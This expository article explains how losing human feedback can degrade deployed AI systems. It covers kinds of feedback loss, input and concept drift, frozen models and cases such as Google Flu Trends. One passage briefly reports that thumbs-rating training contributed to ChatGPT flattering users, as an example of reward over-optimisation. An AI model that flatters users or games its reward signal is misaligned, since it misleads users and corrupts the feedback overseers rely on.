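# Feedback deprivation in deployed AI systems: how losing human feedback can degrade their quality over time

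## What human feedback does for a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software and people around it. Examples include chatbots, code-completion tools, and programs that sort a company's incoming mail. All of these make mistakes, and usually nothing in the model or software marks a bad output as bad, so a person has to notice it. Human feedback is the information people supply about whether an output was right or wanted, and feedback deprivation is a lasting loss of it. A modest worry is that a system nobody corrects falls behind as the world changes. A stronger worry is that its errors also drive away the people who used to correct it, which leads to more errors. Knowing what feedback does for a system that still receives it helps in judging both worries.

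### Training, deployment and retraining

A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs are useful. Many training examples come with a label, which is the correct answer or true outcome for that case. Deployment is when the trained model leaves development and starts making decisions in the real world. Retraining means training the model again, or further, on newer data.

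Most models' weights do not change between training runs, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and argue against it, but it is the norm for several reasons. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list the cost of the training equipment, the risk that new material overwrites what the model could do before, and the evaluation and safety checks that every update requires. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the checks as a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. A released model's test reports, security reviews and sign-offs apply to one particular set of weights, so a changed model needs new ones. Customers also like a model that behaves consistently. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," an IBM architect says in IBM's *AI inches toward a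 more human kind of memory*.

Few systems get reactions as quickly, on as many of their outputs, as Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers train it on whether programmers accept the suggestions. They can release a new version within two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

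### One wrong ticket

Suppose a company help desk receives 10,000 tickets a week, and a model reads each one and sends it to a support team. The model picks the right team 90% of the time, so 1,000 tickets a week go to the wrong team. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal, 2018) describes a real router that assigned more than 90% of emailed tickets by itself and left those with a low confidence score to staff.

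An employee writes that her card has stopped working. She means her door badge, but the model sends the ticket to the team that handles company credit cards. Someone on that team sees the mistake and reassigns the ticket to building security, which fixes the badge a day later than it might have. The ticketing software now holds the text of the request, the team the model chose and a label, which is the team that solved the problem.

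At the end of the month, an engineer collects about 43,000 such records, about 4,300 of which include a correction, and retrains the model on them. She tests the new version on tickets that weren't used in training, then deploys it. The model is now more likely to choose building security for a ticket about a card that won't open a door. A few dozen similar tickets may have shifted the weights enough to cause this change, though one alone would hardly have affected them.

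Nobody confirmed that the other 39,000 tickets were routed correctly. They count as correct because the team that received them kept them. That is a fair assumption at a help desk, where somebody has to work on every ticket and can send a wrong one back. In many other systems, a lack of corrections is much weaker evidence that the output was right.

### Where feedback comes from

Users are the most obvious source of feedback. The employee with the broken badge might click a thumbs-down button, write back that the credit card team can't help her, or complain to her manager. Microsoft's design guidance separates explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, from implicit feedback, which a system gathers from what users do. The two overlap in conversations with chatbots, where people rephrase the question, point out an error with or without giving the right answer, or ask what the reply meant.

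Users often do nothing in response to an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example that a user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as much. Positive remarks make up only 1.25% of the user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because people tend to leave once they have what they want, just as they do when they have given up.

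Operators and reviewers, the staff who work alongside a system, see more than most users do. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 support agents at Airbnb who judged a model's suggested replies while serving customers, on more than 5,000 live cases. The agents chose between two suggestions, said whether they would use the chosen one and why, marked which help documents were relevant, and noted any missing knowledge. Agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% when agents noted it during the case and 63.9% when they noted it afterwards. Agents could make the other judgments afterwards with almost no loss.

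Companies also pay evaluators to score or compare outputs under written guidelines, usually outside live use. At the help desk, this might be a contractor who reads a batch of closed tickets and writes down the right team for each. Evaluators provide feedback steadily and review whatever they receive, but they may want different things from an answer than the people who filed the tickets.

The last source of feedback is the outcome recorded later. The ride-hailing company Lyft learns whether a match between driver and passenger ended in a completed ride, and since 2021 it has used such results to update its matching system while the system is running. A help desk can check whether the employee reopened her ticket within a week. Outcomes don't depend on anyone's willingness to press a button, but they come late, and a ticket may stay closed because the problem went away by itself.

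### Three jobs

Feedback can repair the output in question, show how often the system errs, and supply data for the next update.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a comment helps a model fix an answer. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, in one case changing a database command for deleting inactive accounts so that it deleted all accounts. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a comment about the error. The smaller model fixed 42.7% of the errors without the comment and 77.9% with it, while the larger one fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. On real conversations, the comment raised the smaller model's result from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%. Another model graded the results, and human checkers agreed with it closely on the planted errors but only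 weakly on the real conversations, so the planted-error figures are more reliable. A better model needs less of this help, but even the larger one left about one planted error in seven unfixed without a comment.

Feedback can measure a system's error rate only if the cases people report resemble the cases they don't. Otherwise, each rating can be accurate about one answer while the average is badly misleading about the system. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality was 34% according to its users' ratings and 83% after a statistical correction for which users chose to rate, though the 83% is itself an estimate.

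In a trial at Airbnb, human feedback served as training data for updating a model. On a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, the original model scored 0.658, a version trained on judgments people had made offline scored 0.691, and a version trained on the agents' live judgments scored 0.713. More than half of the gain came from having any human judgments to train on. The live method also cut the time between updates from three months to weeks.

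The amount of information in the feedback also matters. Tablan and colleagues gave an AI agent 97 banking tasks, four times each, and let it keep notes between attempts while its weights stayed fixed. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct steps after a failure. Repeating the tasks favours an agent that has already seen the solution, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the note-keeping system. Still, the order of the two results is easy to believe, because "wrong team, send it to building security" gives the agent the answer, while "wrong team" only rules out one team.

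A system can lose some of these functions of feedback and keep others. Suppose the credit card team gets tired of the reassignment form and instead phones building security about each misrouted ticket, then closes the ticket itself. The employee still gets her badge fixed, but the records show that the credit card team solved the problem, so the error isn't counted and enters the next training set as a correct answer. If staff still use the form and the company cancels the monthly retraining to save money, every ticket eventually reaches the right team and the error rate stays visible, but the model keeps making the same mistakes. The contractor who checks closed tickets can measure the error rate and supply labels, but too late to help the people who wrote in.

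### How chatbots use feedback, and how little of it users give

A chatbot's answer can't be checked against a single correct answer, so developers rely heavily on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid evaluators pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and if the first answer scores higher by d, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Finally, developers train the chatbot further to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model replaces the evaluators in this step, which involves far more answers than they could read.

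Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, added feedback from ordinary users to this scheme at Meta. They kept two reward models trained on evaluators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and built a third to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer. In a live test, the version of the chatbot with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. In the third model's training data, they counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, even when the user liked it.

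Users rarely leave hearts or other ratings. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on an assistant built into a hospital's patient records. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted the same clicks on a coding assistant inside Google, and also looked for approval or annoyance in what programmers typed next. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched ChatGPT conversations for messages in which users expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

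| System | What counts as feedback | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant, September 2025 to April 2026 (Unell and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | 1.6% of interactions (1,196 of 74,729) |
| Google coding assistant, March to May 2025 (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Heart reaction | about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
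| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Positive or negative tone in the user's next message | about 8% of turns |
| ChatGPT (*WildFeedback*) | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction in words | 12.8% of conversations with several turns |

The rows count different things, and a share of conversations will nearly always be higher than a share of messages. But explicit ratings cover 2% or less in every case, and people reveal more in what they type than through the buttons. Nam and colleagues think programmers don't use the buttons because they don't want to interrupt their work. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 regular chatbot users, also lists verifiability as an obstacle, because someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can't report that it is wrong. The feedback people type is mostly negative. At Google, negative messages outnumbered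 positive ones by about seven to one, though some of the negative ones will have been about correct answers that the programmer did not understand.

The few users who rate answers don't represent all users either. In the hospital, nurses rated answers far more often than resident doctors, who used the assistant heavily but seldom rated it. The ratings were still useful for predicting which answers users would reject. After removing follow-up questions and incomplete records, Unell and colleagues used the remaining 878 ratings to build a simple program that made this prediction before the assistant answered. Given one answer that a user rejected and one that a user accepted, it ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time. They retrained it every week on about twenty new ratings.

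## What it means for a system to be deprived of feedback

Feedback deprivation, as used here, is a lasting loss in the amount, timeliness, coverage, informativeness or use of human feedback on a deployed system. The term has no settled technical meaning. *The abstraction habituation model of knowledge worker burnout* (Meaden, 2026) applies it to office workers whose jobs rarely show them the results of their work. Researchers who study AI systems tend to name only parts of the problem. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines "verification latency" as the time between a case and its label, which is infinite if the label never comes. Other terms cover feedback that exists for only some cases, or the wait before a correction takes effect.

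Deprivation here means a lasting loss of feedback, so it excludes an afternoon when a help desk's reassignment form is broken. Loss is harder to define because it implies an earlier level of feedback to compare with. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way for users to send feedback about those features. These products may never have had feedback to lose, but their makers hear as little from users as a company that removed its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so it makes sense to treat the two cases alike.

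### Five kinds of loss

Suppose the contractor at the help desk checks a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 tickets closed each week, and the company cuts the sample to 100. This reduces only the amount of feedback. Because the sample is still random, the measured error rate is still right on average, but it is less precise. If the true rate is 10%, nearly all the weekly results would fall between 8% and 12% before the cut, and between about 4% and 16% after it.

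The loss of feedback is worse for rare kinds of ticket. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the chance that a run of W cases contains no checked example of a rare kind as (1 − pb)^(W − d), where p is the share of cases of that kind, b is the share checked at random, and d is the delay before the result arrives, counted in cases. If five tickets a week are about door badges and results arrive at once, the contractor used to need about six weeks for a 95% chance of seeing a checked example, but needs more than a year at 100 checks a week.

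Sometimes a system loses feedback because its operator stops asking for it. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), staff in homeless services recall that their county used to invite comments on its assessment tools, but they felt that it stopped when it adopted an AI tool. County workers described colleagues who doubted that anyone but an AI expert could give much useful feedback on it.

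Feedback can also come later. Fewer checks multiply the wait in the formula, but a delay adds to it, so a two-week delay turns six weeks into eight. At the help desk, the credit card team might reassign its misrouted tickets once a month instead of the same day. If the engineer retrains the model just before the team does this, those tickets all count as correct. Even prompt feedback can take effect slowly. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines "correction lag" as the time between feedback and the point when the system consistently gives corrected answers to similar questions. Two systems can end up equally accurate even if one kept making the mistake for much longer.

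Delays in feedback don't always do much harm. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tested a model that shares its work with a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. Reports on whether the expert had been right made the model slightly more accurate, even when they came only once every five or ten steps, or were inaccurate or incomplete. The gain was small because the expert's accuracy rose and fell much as it had during training, which left the model little to learn. The reports helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, and the larger the drop, the more they helped. Feedback seems to be most useful when something departs from the expected pattern.

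Losing feedback on some kinds of case is a different problem from getting less feedback overall, even if the totals look the same. Suppose the credit card team stops making corrections and every other team carries on. The number of corrections falls only slightly, but the records no longer show any of the errors that reach the credit card team. The contractor's 100 random tickets would still give the right error rate on average, but the corrections no longer can, however many the other teams make. Frik and colleagues found products that accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile versions, which excludes feedback from people on phones in much the same way. The system's own behaviour may also cause the gap. An assistant that offers help unasked can see a user reject a poor suggestion, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, but when it stays silent it can't observe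 whether the user needed help.

Less informative feedback often looks like an improvement. If the help desk replaced its reassignment form with a single "wrong team" button, which takes a second to press, it might well receive more reports. But the reports would no longer include the right team, and Tablan and colleagues found that their agent gained much more from full corrections than from learning only whether it had succeeded. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One of them, who worked on a legal research tool, found thumbs ratings of little use because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which. Some teams add a menu of likely complaints.

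Finally, an organisation can collect feedback and not use it. The contractor might report every month that 14% of tickets go to the wrong team, and the report might sit unread in a shared folder. Neglect is one reason, but 17 of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning their findings into improvements even when they tried. One team learned that a user found its chatbot patronising, but couldn't tell from that whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the replies. A low score on a precise measure can be just as hard to trace to a cause, because the model, its settings and the document search all affect the result. This loss falls outside Prati and de Faria's mathematics, which deals with whether and when a label arrives, not whether anyone uses it.

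### Four neighbouring problems

Feedback deprivation is a change in what people report about the system, whereas drift is a change in the world. In input drift, different kinds of cases arrive, such as a wave of tickets about new laptops. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same kind of case, as when the company makes human resources responsible for door badges. Either can happen with plenty of feedback, although missing labels make drift harder to follow. *AiGAS-dEVL* (2024) notes that researchers long worked on drift and missing labels separately.

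*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more AI-generated data. But *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. Model collapse is a problem with training data, so a model that nobody retrains can't undergo it, however little feedback it gets.

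Reward over-optimisation means pursuing a flawed score so far that the score rises while quality falls. It can happen even when feedback is abundant. As Frik and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported in 2025 that a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings had contributed to ChatGPT flattering its users.

Noisy feedback arrives but is partly wrong or misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines the possibility that a complaint may result from a badly written request rather than a bad answer. If such mistakes are random, more feedback averages them out, but averaging doesn't help when the feedback is missing.

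### The argument, step by step

The argument for worrying about feedback deprivation has five premises, the fourth of which is meant to follow from the first three.

1. The system makes errors, or will make them as conditions change.
2. Only people or outcomes outside the system can reveal some of those errors.
3. The system loses that feedback, and nothing equally informative replaces it.
4. So those errors persist, and nobody counts them.
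5. Persisting errors drive away users, weaken reviewers or contaminate training data, and this causes more errors.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for nearly any system. Premise 2 claims only that *some* errors need outside help to fix. The same claim about all errors would be false, because capable models can fix many errors without a user's comment, as the larger model did in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

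The step to premise 4 has a gap. A company can get rid of old errors without learning anything from its own staff by buying a newer model that routes more tickets correctly. This is a realistic option because new models appear every few weeks. It works best for errors that better general ability would fix. Somebody would still have to supply the fact that people at this company say "card" when they mean a door badge.

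If premises 1 to 4 all hold, they support only the weaker claim that an uncorrected system falls behind, a much milder outcome than a spiral. Practical advice on machine learning often makes only this weaker claim. For example, SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models* warns that without deliberate ways of collecting feedback, "models stagnate relative to real user needs".

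A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let e be the percentage of tickets that go to the wrong team this month. Next month's percentage is

e + d + ke − ce,

where d is the new errors caused by changes at the company, k is the number of further errors that each existing error brings about, and c is the share of existing errors that somebody fixes for good. The values that follow are invented. Start at 10%, let reorganisations add one percentage point a month, and set k and c to zero. After a year, 22% of tickets go wrong. The month the company stops reorganising, the rate stops rising, because the errors themselves do nothing to create new ones.

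If premise 5 is added and every ten errors cause one more each month (k = 0.1), the error rate reaches about 53% after a year. It reaches 31% even if the company never reorganises. This decline is self-reinforcing, meaning that a fall in quality leads to a further fall, and premises 1 to 4 do not imply it.

Premise 5 doesn't guarantee a runaway decline either. If somebody still fixes 15% of the errors each month, the error rate levels off at 20%. That is bad, since the rate would have settled near 7% if errors didn't cause new ones, but it is stable. The decline runs away only if errors cause new errors faster than the remaining correction removes them.

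There is also good reason to think premise 5 is often false. Most of the messages that Nam and colleagues counted were negative, which suggests that errors normally prompt complaints. More errors should therefore bring more correction, which pushes quality back up. A spiral can start only if people give up complaining and leave, reviewers stop noticing errors, or wrong answers enter the training data as right ones. The last of these happened at the help desk when the credit card team replaced the reassignment form with phone calls.

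### Hard cases

A program that plays checkers is the clearest example of a system that can do without feedback. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Computers worked backwards from the end of the game to settle all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. This produced an explicit strategy that never loses from the starting position. The rules of checkers don't drift, so premise 1 fails. If everyone stopped commenting on the program's moves, it would still meet the definition of feedback deprivation, but no harm would follow.

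Behdin and colleagues use this program as their example of a system that needs no further learning, and write that learning would not improve its win rate. That claim is slightly too strong. The proof guarantees at least a draw, but it doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, so the program might draw a game it could have won. More computer search could fix this without human feedback. Human feedback would become necessary only if the aim changed, for example to giving beginners an enjoyable game, because they may have complaints about an opponent that never loses that no proof can address.

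A frozen model in a stable setting is a harder case for the argument. If nothing changes at the help desk, a model that misroutes 10% of tickets will keep misrouting 10%. Its errors persist, so premise 4 can be true, but its quality doesn't fall. Even the weaker claim requires a changing world as well as missing feedback. But an operator who has stopped checking has no good grounds for calling a setting stable. Behdin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that repeats one task. Its joints wear, and its accuracy drifts although the job looks the same every day.

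A system can also be deprived of feedback when people rate its failures positively. For example, an employee asks the help desk's chatbot why her badge doesn't work, gets a confident but wrong explanation, clicks thumbs up and goes home. *MonitrLLM* (2026) notes that thumbs ratings record whether an answer satisfied someone in the moment, not whether the person could use it. The number of ratings could double while information about errors disappears, so this counts as deprivation if positive ratings have replaced corrections. But a user who approves of an apparent failure isn't always mistaken. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about watching people try out a voice assistant that did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted because it had done what she wanted.

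When staff check a model daily but never update it, they still collect feedback but don't use it to improve the model. Premise 4 is then only partly true, because the errors persist but somebody counts them. Counting them is very useful if it leads people to send certain tickets to a human, warn users or switch the system off, but in practice it may not lead to any action. A governance specialist in the same interviews said she had asked what her company would do about a poor score for whether answers matched their source documents. The best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

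Losing human feedback looks least serious in programming, because automatic tests can run the code and report failures within seconds. Premise 3 fails for the errors that the tests cover, since something just as informative has replaced the person. But people decided what those tests should check, and a test checks for what they wanted when they wrote it. If the help desk's software includes a test that badge tickets go to building security, and the company then hands badges to human resources, the test will keep passing while the router sends those tickets to the wrong department, and it will fail once the router is corrected.

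## What happens to a model that is no longer updated

A model's weights don't degrade over time, so without updates the help-desk model will send a given ticket to the same team in five years as it does today. Its accuracy can still fall, because the tickets and the right answers change. This is the weaker of the two worries about feedback deprivation. The evidence for it is fairly good, but the size of the fall varies greatly between systems.

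### Input drift and concept drift

Call a case x and its right answer y. At the help desk, x is the text of a ticket and y is the team that should handle it. P(x) is the probability that the next ticket is x, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right team for that ticket. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) multiplies the two to get the probability of a ticket arriving together with its right answer:

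P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

Input drift is a change over time in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Some authors call both concept drift, and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "virtual drift" and "real drift", respectively, as other names for them.

If a frozen model picks team f(x) for ticket x, its accuracy is the sum, over all possible tickets, of P(x) times the probability that f(x) is the right team for x. Since f is fixed, accuracy can change only if P(x) or P(y | x) changes, where P(x) is the probability of receiving ticket x and P(y | x) is the probability that team y is right for it.

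As an example of input drift, suppose 80% of tickets are routine and the model gets 95% of those right, while the other 20% are unusual and it gets 70% of those right. Overall accuracy is 90%. Then the company hands out new laptops, and the unusual share grows to 40%. Accuracy drops to 85%, even though no ticket's right answer has changed. Input drift can also raise accuracy, to 92.5% if the unusual share later shrinks to 10%.

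To illustrate concept drift, suppose the company moves payroll questions, which are 6% of tickets, from finance to human resources. Employees word these questions as they did before, and the model keeps sending them to finance, so accuracy immediately falls by up to six percentage points.

A large change in the inputs doesn't reliably mean a large loss of accuracy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) looked at records of 590,000 card and online payments that researchers use to study fraud. Of the 428 measurements in each record, 190 had clearly shifted by the second half of the period, but a model trained on the first half did not get consistently worse.

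### How often models decline

The most widely quoted experiment on ageing models is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They collected 32 datasets, each covering several years: waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four types of model on each dataset (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network), which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset.

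For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. A simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured the error. It then measured the error again on data from a randomly chosen number of days later, and took the ratio:

relative error = (mean squared error later) / (mean squared error at training time).

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 2 means a typical error is about 41% larger.

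Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs they tested, even though their selection criteria favoured stability. They left out datasets with gaps or sudden jumps, and kept only models that predicted well at the start.

The degradation took several forms. In the gradual pattern, the error ratio rose at most linearly and sometimes fell temporarily. In the sudden pattern, a model worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On the Basel weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year before its errors rose sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate for several years. In the third pattern, the median error barely changed but the spread widened, so the best predictions stayed good and the bad ones got much worse. Anyone tracking only the median would have missed this. Some models' errors also rose and fell with the seasons, and training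 on three months of weather instead of a full year made these swings larger.

The 91% is a share of model-dataset pairs in a simulation, and those pairs are not a sample of the systems people use. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns pathologists against the common mistake of reading the figure as the share of deployed AI models that get worse. Fifteen of the 32 datasets cover airports and eleven cover stocks. All the models predicted a number, such as a delay in minutes, and none of them wrote text or sorted tickets. Vela and colleagues also don't say how large a rise in error they counted as degradation.

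The stock results may also be due to how random forests work. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it can't predict a price above the highest one it has seen. If a stock climbs steadily for three years, the forest will fall further behind each month, however well it was built.

Vela and colleagues found that the same data broke one model and left another unharmed. How much harm a given drift does therefore depends heavily on the model, so measuring the drift alone won't predict the harm. They take the result as evidence that ageing is separate from drift, which is hard to accept as stated because a frozen model's expected error can't change unless P(x) or P(y | x) does.

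Some models stay accurate for many years without updates. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a model that estimates which intensive-care patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals will die. The researchers trained one version on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. On the scale explained below, the 2008 version scored 0.852, the 2017 version scored 0.878, and the 2013 version scored highest, at 0.881. The factors that make a patient likely to die in intensive care evidently change slowly.

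### Worse than a coin toss

Online forums change much faster. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) built a classifier to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, would attract many views. They trained one copy on questions from April to July 2024 and then did not update it for a year.

The researchers scored the classifier by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular question above a randomly chosen unpopular one. The 72% for the hospital assistant's rejected answers was also an ROC-AUC score. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The frozen copy started at about 0.76 and was below 0.45 after 52 weeks.

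A score below 0.5 means that the classifier puts the two questions in the wrong order more often than the right one. Reversing its ranking would raise the score from 0.45 to 0.55. A model that had lost all predictive power would score about 0.5. A score well below that generally requires concept drift, in which the features that used to go with popularity now go with obscurity. The gap below 0.5 is too small here to support much of a conclusion, but the fall from 0.76 is large.

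Fono and colleagues retrained a second copy of the model every 13 weeks on all the data up to that point. Its score mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, but rose to about 0.80 in the weeks when they retrained it. Retraining therefore worked, but much of the gain was lost before the next retraining.

*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports a more extreme reversal. The researchers trained models on an early period to predict which callers would hang up before anyone answered. On calls from a later period, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.38. By then staff had become more skilled and managers had changed the staffing, so fewer callers gave up, and the signs that had predicted hanging up now predicted the opposite. When the researchers added data on the centre's operations, one type of model trained on the same early period scored 0.715 on the later calls. If a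 model's inputs include the thing that changed, what looked like concept drift becomes a change in those inputs, which the model may be able to handle.

### Rankings can survive while probabilities go wrong

Hospitals use models to predict which emergency patients will need to be admitted. A model could rank patients correctly from most to least likely to be admitted and still give all of them probabilities that are too low. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of admission are admitted.

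*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tracked ROC-AUC and calibration error over a simulated deployment from 2019 to 2024. Without retraining, the model's ROC-AUC fell moderately, from 0.852 to 0.799, while its calibration error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. After 2022, it increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated most likely to be admitted. With weekly retraining, ROC-AUC fell only to 0.838, and calibration error improved to 1.78.

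Records from an Australian hospital support the same conclusion. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Left unchanged, the model averaged 0.875, compared with 0.893 when it was retrained every six months. Most of the decline came between 2020 and 2022. Although the gap was small, the unchanged model's forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need each day got worse, and one of the main reasons for having the model was to make these forecasts.

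A bed forecast adds up each patient's probability of needing a bed, so 100 patients with a 30% chance each should fill about 30 beds. If the true chance has risen to 36%, the forecast is about six beds short, even if the model still ranks every patient perfectly. Whether a frozen model has declined therefore depends on whether people use its probabilities or only its ranking.

### Language models and search

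A language model's weights reflect the text its developers had collected when they trained it. If a user asks about something that changed later, the model may confidently give the old answer. The usual remedy is a search tool, which finds current documents and adds them to the request without changing the weights.

Search can keep a chatbot's answers current for facts that somebody has written down. If the company updates its directory when human resources takes over payroll questions, a chatbot that searches the directory can give the right answer the same day. If nobody updates it, the chatbot will repeat the old entry. Search moves the job of keeping the system current from the people who train the model to the people who maintain the documents.

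Finding the right document isn't enough either. In the banking tasks that Tablan and colleagues used, the agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. With search but no memory of earlier attempts, Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 24.8%. Earlier tests of the same tasks put the relevant documents directly into the model's instructions. Even then, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time, though newer models will probably do better.

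These tasks test knowledge that a model never had, rather than knowledge that has gone out of date. Outdated knowledge might be harder to deal with, because the model has an old answer it can give.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a model falling behind is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008. It used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this number, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers had chosen search terms whose popularity rose and fell with the CDC's past figures.

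The system missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised it, and it then began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 paper in *Science* by David Lazer and three colleagues, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were roughly double the CDC's figure. One likely cause was that Google kept changing its search engine and had begun to suggest health-related searches to users. People's searches changed for reasons unrelated to how many of them had flu, which is an example of concept drift.

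The CDC figures needed to correct Google Flu Trends were public throughout. Lazer and his colleagues showed that three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two sources, and adjusting Google's estimates as new CDC figures arrived, was more accurate than using either source alone. Google therefore failed to use available feedback, which would have been enough even though it arrived late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

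### What continued feedback adds

Two of the largest examples of learning after deployment are Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft's system added millions of rides and more than $30 million a year in revenue, and shortened the wait for pickup. The system has to deal with changes it causes itself, since a driver sent across town is no longer available for the next passenger nearby. Before using it everywhere, Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods.

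The figures for both systems come from the companies themselves, which had an incentive to publish favorable ones. The figures also compare a learning system with whatever the company used before, so they don't show how fast either system would decline if the feedback stopped. Cursor Tab does seem unusually dependent on a steady supply of feedback. Its training method requires reactions to suggestions from the current version. Each update, which can come every two hours, makes older reactions much less useful, so the company can't stockpile feedback for later training.

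Dasari's experiments give a cleaner comparison because they use the same simple model and the same data with and without feedback. One version of the model adjusted slightly after every case, as soon as the right answer arrived, while the other stayed frozen. Halfway through, Dasari changed which answers were right. On artificial data, the learning model then averaged 77% accuracy and the frozen one 51%. On records of network traffic, where the task was to spot attacks, the figures were 96% and 29%. Dasari introduced much of this drift deliberately, so the gaps are weak evidence of how fast real systems decline. They show, however, that small corrections after each case can make up for a very large change. Adding full retraining to these corrections brought no worthwhile improvement.

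An agent can learn from feedback even when its model's weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues' note-keeping agent did this by writing each lesson as a short rule, "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. With full corrections, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents that could only search the policy documents did no better on the fourth attempt than on the first.

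The notes also worked for a different model. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, which was better than it did with its own. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, also improved, to 31.4%, when it read Mistral Large's notes. A company that buys a newer model to deal with old errors can keep what its staff taught the old one, provided that somebody recorded it outside the model's weights.

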